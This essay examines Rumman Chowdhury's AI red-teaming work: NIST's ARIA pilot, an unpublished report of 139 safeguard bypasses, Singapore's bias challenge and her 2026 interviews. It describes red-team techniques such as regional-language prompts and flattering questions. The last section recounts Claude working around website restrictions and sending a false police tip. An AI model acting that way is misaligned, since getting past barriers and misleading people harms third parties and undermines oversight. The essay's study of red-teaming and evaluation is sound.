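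The pilot thus had one test for a danger that worries people concerned with catastrophe and two for harms Chowdhury had worked on for years. The television test is probably the weakest substitute, because AI companies train their models specifically to refuse requests about pathogens, while hardly any train them to withhold plot spoilers. A chatbot that gives away a plot may still refuse to give out information about anthrax. The test is better suited to studying how people coax information out of a system in general, which was part of what NIST wanted to learn.

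Humane Intelligence ran the red-teaming in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enrol online, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), which Chowdhury co-wrote, reports that 457 people did. Participants first attacked three language models. The organisers then chose people from the 30 highest scorers for a second round on 24–26 October at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, where two teams attacked office software from four companies. The teams also judged whether NIST's official list of generative-AI risks was a useful guide for red-teamers.

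The report on the Arlington round has never been officially published. WIRED reported on the results in August 2025, and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises its account. About 40 researchers took part and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when people asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Some of the categories on NIST's list were too vague to use. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how many of the 139 were serious.

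Several people told WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected hostility to anything connected with diversity. But a former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been "very difficult" under Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. In July 2025 the new administration's AI action plan called for much the same kind of red-teaming, and for NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. In their October 2025 paper, Kennedy and colleagues still identified their partner at Arlington only as an "undisclosed" part of the US government and gave no count of what the teams had found.

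NIST did publish the results of the main pilot that November, and the red-teamers' instructions still included "harmful bias". So the administration had not stopped all such work, whatever happened to the Arlington report. Grading was also still a problem, as it had been at DEF CON. In NIST (2025), trained annotators read 508 conversations, and in 111 of 741 initial judgements they could not tell whether a chatbot had broken its rules. After calibration, they found a violation in 49 of 267 judgements, or 18 per cent.

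In the pilot, NIST tested each application with scripted questions, with red-teamers, and with people using it normally. In its example scores, the travel planner did worst against red-teamers, the television application in normal use, and the meal planner on the scripted questions. A red-teaming contest like the one at DEF CON would have missed the worst result for two of the three applications, though three are too few to generalise from.

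### The Singapore challenge

Humane Intelligence's other large government project that autumn dealt only with present harms. It organised a contest with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) to find cultural stereotypes in four models: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore built for south-east Asia. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the design. In workshops beforehand, experts from nine Asian countries chose the kinds of bias that mattered most in their countries. The Indian experts added caste to the list, and the South Korean experts added physical appearance. In November 2024, 54 of these experts tested the models in Singapore, once in English and once in their own languages. Another 308 people took part online in December.

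| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 308 |
| Responses they flagged as biased | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Responses annotators accepted as biased | 1,335 | 1,887 |
| Share accepted | 60% | 61% |

The organisers told participants to write as ordinary users with no wish to cause trouble. Flattering questions worked especially well. For example, a model might decline to name the Korean province with the ugliest people but name the one with the prettiest.

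In the in-person round, 86 per cent of the successes took only one message, but the organisers had rewarded single messages because these are easier to turn into automated tests. Regional languages accounted for 69 per cent of the successes, which suggests that safeguards are weaker outside English. IMDA concedes that the testers' fluency partly influenced this figure, and not every model officially supported every language. Still, the Arlington teams reportedly got terrorism advice out of Llama in Marathi and Telugu. Weaker safeguards outside English would matter to people worried about mass murder as well as to those worried about stereotypes.

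Singapore has continued the contest. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a new round with more than 80 participants from 14 countries, who this time looked for leaks of private data.

### What governments meant by "safety"

Singapore called a contest about stereotypes an "AI safety" challenge, and the Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) described it as supporting testing by an international network of AI safety institutes. A year before the contest, the British government had used the word "safety" for a summit that leaned towards existential risk.

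In the United States, much of this broadening happened through Biden's executive order of October 2023, whose title included the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy". The order led to the Homeland Security board, which was assigned to infrastructure, and to two quite different projects at NIST. NIST launched ARIA in May 2024 and released draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models two months later. A later version of that guidance focused on people who deliberately use a model to harm public safety or national security. For ARIA, by contrast, NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) described red-teaming as a search for flaws such as "false, toxic, or discriminatory outputs".

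Politicians had been grouping these dangers together since at least the June 2023 hearing where Chowdhury testified. *Artificial Intelligence*, the opening statement by the committee's senior Democrat (Lofgren, 2023), covered misinformation, discrimination, cybersecurity and then the "existential risks" that "some have even posited". A broad term was convenient for officials because they could fund work on all of these without deciding which mattered most. Extinction was usually the least explicit of the dangers. The misuse guidance bears on it only indirectly, because the guidance covers deliberate misuse rather than loss of control.

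The broad meaning of "AI safety" helped Chowdhury because it let her do "AI safety" work for a government while focusing entirely on bias. The Decoder calls Humane Intelligence an "AI safety company". The drawback is that a new government can keep the term and change what it covers, as the 2025 action plan tried to do with NIST's framework. And if one institute has to cover everything, its staff must choose between work on bias and work on catastrophe when money is short, which raises the distraction argument again within a single budget.

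### Influence or legitimacy

Chowdhury may have worked with governments to draw their attention towards present harms. ARIA fits that interpretation. In December 2023 she asked Congress for safety testing that included bias, and within six months NIST had a programme, which she helped design, that treated unequal performance as a risk alongside biological danger. It is hard to say how much of that was her doing, because her nine co-authors might have included bias without her. Singapore is stronger evidence, because Humane Intelligence supplied the testing platform and helped analyse the results, and the contest looked for biases that Western tests mostly ignore.

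The less friendly reading is that she lent her name to an agenda she had criticised. This charge is stronger about corporate power than about extinction, since none of these bodies focused on extinction. In 2023 she complained about the concentration of power in AI, and the next year she joined a board that was full of chief executives and had no powers and no duty to meet in public. The department could point to her as proof that it had consulted critics. Singh and colleagues ask of public red-teaming, "Is the public an object being secured, or a resource being used?" One could ask much the same about a critic on an advisory board.

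On the available evidence, her technical work for governments achieved more than her seat on the board. Huffman ended her membership with one memorandum. The testing programme she helped design is still running, and in September 2026 NIST released a manual for running ARIA-style evaluations, though she is not among its authors.

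## What she has said and built since 2024

NIST's 2024 red-teaming exercise let the public report faults in AI systems, but only for a few weeks and only in systems the organisers had chosen. In a TED talk that year, Chowdhury argued for a permanent "right to repair" AI. The phrase comes from campaigns to let people fix their own phones and tractors without the manufacturer's permission.

### The right to repair

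She returned to the idea in *Resilience Starts With Us*, a 2025 keynote for the data protection company Commvault. She said red-teaming was a starting point because it gives people the knowledge and the reflex to say, "hey, something's wrong here".

A farmer with the right parts and software can mend a tractor, but someone who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Bengali can usually only report it to the company. Retraining the model takes access and money that few users have. For most commercial systems, Chowdhury's right to repair would amount to a right to complain and get an answer, unless companies released their models for other people to modify.

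In June 2025 she told Business Insider she was a "tech optimist", according to the Berkman Klein Center. She said the problem was how people applied AI, and that the technology had not yet reached its full potential for good. She also warned users not to let AI think for them.

In her Commvault keynote, Chowdhury was again both hopeful and suspicious. She said the US Air Force once had seats built to the average of more than 4,000 pilots on ten body measurements, and the seats fitted none of them. When the Air Force then demanded seats that would suit 95 per cent of pilots, the manufacturers protested that this was impossible, but they eventually made the seats adjustable. She thinks technology companies repeat the Air Force's original mistake when they expect people to adapt to a product's limits, and she calls the result "the retrofit human".

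She opened with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when an early-warning system reported an American missile launch. Petrov judged it a false alarm, and Chowdhury called him the reason "we're all alive today". She said his job was to push the button, but he was supposed to report the launch to his superiors, who would decide what to do. She also said he doubted the alarm because the Cold War had not escalated much, though 1983 was one of its tensest years. Petrov later said a real first strike would have involved far more than the five missiles the system showed.

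Still, her choice of example is striking, because in 2023 she had mocked the idea that AI would "come alive and set off nuclear weapons". Petrov's machine wasn't alive, but it could have contributed to a nuclear war by being wrong while people trusted it. She asked whether someone in his position today could refuse to follow the AI's output or would have to obey it. Her question is about catastrophe, but it doesn't assume that the machine has intentions.

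### A company with the same name

In 2025 Chowdhury stepped down as chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and formed a public benefit corporation of the same name, according to Humane Intelligence's *Our History & Milestones*. Mala Kumar became the nonprofit's interim executive director. The nonprofit is raising money for bias bounties, red-teaming events and a red-teaming web application it launched in 2025.

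A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter includes a public purpose, which its directors have to weigh against the shareholders' financial interests. Unlike a nonprofit, it can sell shares. That is a plausible reason for the change, since software is expensive to build and grants are unreliable. The legal form guarantees little about how a company behaves, and Anthropic, which Chowdhury has criticised sharply, is also a public benefit corporation.

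Tech Policy Press describes her company's product as "inclusive infrastructure for Generative AI evaluation". In *AI Is Killing Free Will*, an April 2026 podcast interview with Info-Tech Research Group, Chowdhury said that the nonprofit was meant to build a community of independent evaluators and that the company is building what they need to do the work. She asked how someone who wants to be an evaluator, and may already have some consulting work, can do the job efficiently and well. She wants evaluation to become a profession with certificates and legal protection, open to people who know a subject from experience, and she does not want technology companies to pay evaluators.

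She explains more clearly what kind of evaluation she has in mind in *Reality Check*, a May 2025 position paper written with Reva Schwartz, lead author of NIST's ARIA plan, and 18 others. The paper distinguishes a system's immediate outputs from the longer-term effects of using it. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, can measure how often a system answers correctly, but not whether an AI assistant improves the quality of people's work or whether they come to rely on it too much.

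They propose starting with the people whom a system will affect. Those people and the evaluators would agree on the problem, the goal and what would probably happen without the evaluation. They would define terms such as "abusive content" precisely enough to test. Red-teamers would then look for failures, and field tests would measure how often those failures happen to ordinary users, which the DEF CON contest could not do. The whole process would be slow and expensive, and some of the effects would take years to appear.

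Chowdhury was blunter about existing tests on Future Around & Find Out, another 2026 podcast, calling the benchmarks companies publish with new models "basically spelling tests". That is an unfair description of benchmarks that give models long programming tasks, though even these measure little of what happens when a hospital or school buys the product.

Chowdhury wants independent evaluation to give people agency, by which she means a real say in what companies build and how others use it on them. Someone rejected for a job by an employer's software cannot inspect that software. An evaluator could give that person evidence for a complaint or lawsuit, or give a buyer a reason to choose another product. But the evidence only helps if someone has the power to act on it.

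After New York brought in a law requiring audits of hiring algorithms, companies asked Chowdhury to help them comply, and she told Info-Tech that she turned them down. Legislators had weakened the law so much that anyone with a spreadsheet could pass, and she called it "legal theater". She thought it was worse than having no law, because rejected applicants now had to challenge an algorithm that had officially passed.

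Her own company could face the same problem. According to the podcast's notes, the company aims to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and compliant", which sounds like a service for the businesses that build or use them. If those businesses pay for the evaluations, they will have some influence over what evaluators test and publish, much as companies have some influence over the financial auditors they choose and pay. Chowdhury's refusal of the New York work suggests that she takes this problem seriously, but her successors and competitors may not.

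### The 2026 interviews

*Tech Abolitionism vs. Pragmatic Engagement*, a page in StationLM's podcast index, dates the Info-Tech interview to 13 April 2026. The host, Geoff Nielson, asked Chowdhury what concerned her most about AI. "Consolidation of power, lack of agency," she said, adding that the two were one thing, since most people have less say as fewer people hold more power.

She cited Pew Research Center surveys in which Americans' trust in AI had fallen year after year, and said people understood the technology well enough but objected to who controlled it. She also recalled telling an audience in 2017 never to use the DNA-testing company 23andMe, which later went bankrupt. She said private equity had bought it, but the buyer was a nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, a co-founder of the company. Customers had not chosen that owner for their genetic data either.

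Nielson pointed out that enormous numbers of people use these products. Chowdhury agreed that consumers had some responsibility, but said that people feel differently about a burden they have chosen. Her example was marathon runners, who get up at absurd hours to train but would resent an employer who made them start work at 4.30. She was enjoying AI agents herself and had set one up to email her every day about discounted e-books, but she thought people who gave an agent access to their bank accounts were insane. According to the notes to *Future Around & Find Out*, she is more excited about agents than about any earlier kind of AI.

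Her harshest remarks were about human-like language. She told Nielson that chatbots say "I feel" and "I'm sorry" because companies designed them to, and that this makes people forget that somebody built the product. Headline writers then report that an AI model erased a company's database, when they would say that any other product had failed. This is her old complaint about moral outsourcing. She said Anthropic was worse than OpenAI in this respect, because it talked about models' intent and had a team studying the welfare of the AI, and she called all of this "theater."

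She has a good case about chatbots' manners. A company can change how its product talks, and some users do get the wrong idea. According to the podcast notes, she gets an email about once a month from a stranger who thinks AI is alive. Her charge against the welfare team is weaker, because it is about motives and she gave no evidence that the researchers were insincere. If they concluded that models had interests, the company would be under pressure to limit what it did with its own products, which is a reason to doubt that the work is a publicity exercise.

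She said talk of a mind greater than ours suits the companies because it hides that they now define artificial general intelligence in economic terms, as the automation of valuable work. OpenAI's definition is less of a recent retreat than she implied, since its 2018 charter already referred to "economically valuable work". But she is right that most people would be surprised by an economic definition.

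She also objected to predictions of sudden upheaval. She compared saying that AI will automate every job within 18 months to announcing that a meteor will hit the Earth tomorrow, because nobody can plan for either. Senior engineers who expect to lose their own jobs, she argued, will not spend time creating openings for graduates. Meanwhile, she said, young people are struggling to find entry-level work, and employers and governments could do something about that over the next three to five years.

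In the Commvault keynote, she had cited research to support this more moderate view. By her account, the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise productivity by less than 1 per cent over ten years. In a Harvard experiment with about 800 Procter & Gamble employees, teams with AI produced the largest share of the best solutions. Both are reasons to doubt that people will soon have nothing to do, though an experiment with one year's models cannot show how later models will affect employment.

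Her complaint about panic is strongest against predictions with very short deadlines. It does not show that those predictions are false, and it applies poorly to the 2023 extinction statement, which gave no date and was in effect a request to plan.

Chowdhury has made no known public response to the extinction warnings made in September 2026 by Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who has led research at Anthropic on models that deceive their developers. Her silence doesn't show what she thinks of the warnings. She told Nielson that she had largely stayed off social media since losing her job at Twitter.

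### "Window dressing"

Chowdhury criticized her own role as well as the companies. She told Nielson that she constantly wonders whether people like her do harm by staying in the field, because "we're giving window dressing when there's a fundamental problem". She said people in her position are not "tech abolitionists", even when they borrow the language, because a real abolitionist would have nothing to do with the technology, an option she had seriously considered.

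The worry is reasonable, since the DEF CON contest and the Homeland Security board both offered good publicity to institutions she wanted to hold to account. She had more direct influence at Twitter. Her team was part of the engineering division that supplied machine-learning tools to the rest of the company, so she attended engineering meetings as a colleague and could raise problems without permission. That influence lasted only as long as her employer wanted it. An outside company like her new one is safer from a hostile owner, but it has to persuade the people inside to listen.

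She told Nielson she carries on partly because she sees evidence that people can push back, such as candidates in Texas campaigning on data privacy and courts ruling, years later, against some of Elon Musk's actions. Her other reason was closer to faith: "I need to believe that people are going to do the right thing." She had little patience with critics who offer no way forward, because they leave their audience feeling helpless. She counted herself among the "builders", who she said included lawyers and auditors as well as programmers.

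### Do agents only execute commands?

In the same interview, Chowdhury said that an AI agent that does damage is "simply executing a command". She added that the command might be "poorly specified", or that developers might have failed to guard against "bad decisions".

Six months later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), a report that makes a good test of this. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Fortune described a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

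Chowdhury's description fits part of what happened. People had set Claude to work, and neither their instructions nor its training reliably made it stop at a barrier, which could be called a poorly specified command. But the command was to finish a task, not to get around a restriction, and Claude came up with the workaround itself. People can also say after any failure that a better command would have prevented it, so the explanation is hard to refute and not much use for predicting the next failure. She compared agents to a server that catches fire and destroys data, but a burning server doesn't look for another route when it is blocked, as Claude did.

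Talking about a machine's goals can be useful without the kind of anthropomorphism that Chowdhury dislikes. To predict what an agent will do at the next barrier, an engineer needs to know what results its training has made it pursue, and how persistently. Chess players similarly ask what a program is trying to do with its queen, without supposing that it has feelings about the queen.

Her phrase "poorly specified" is also closer to the argument of people who fear extinction than she probably meant, since one of their main scenarios starts with a badly specified goal. Chowdhury treats bad specification as a reason to stop talking about the machine's intentions, while they see it as the danger, because a slightly wrong instruction can do much more damage when the system carrying it out is good at getting past obstacles.

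She would probably reply that a product failed and its maker is answerable, though this is an inference because she made her remarks before the report came out. Anthropic built Claude and gave it access to live websites. She would probably also dislike the phrase "unintended model actions", because it makes the model the one that acted. She would be right about responsibility. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a decision only people could make. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", and that complaint makes sense only against a company.

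Her description explains whom the police should blame and who has to fix the product, but not why Claude kept going. An engineer who thinks only of faulty commands may add another prohibition without expecting the agent to find a way around that too.

The episode does support her case for testing systems in use. *Reality Check* warned that fixed benchmarks can miss failures that appear only after deployment, and Claude's workarounds happened on live websites. But they happened during Anthropic's own evaluations and internal work, so an independent evaluator would have needed the kind of access Chowdhury asked Congress for in 2023 to catch them.
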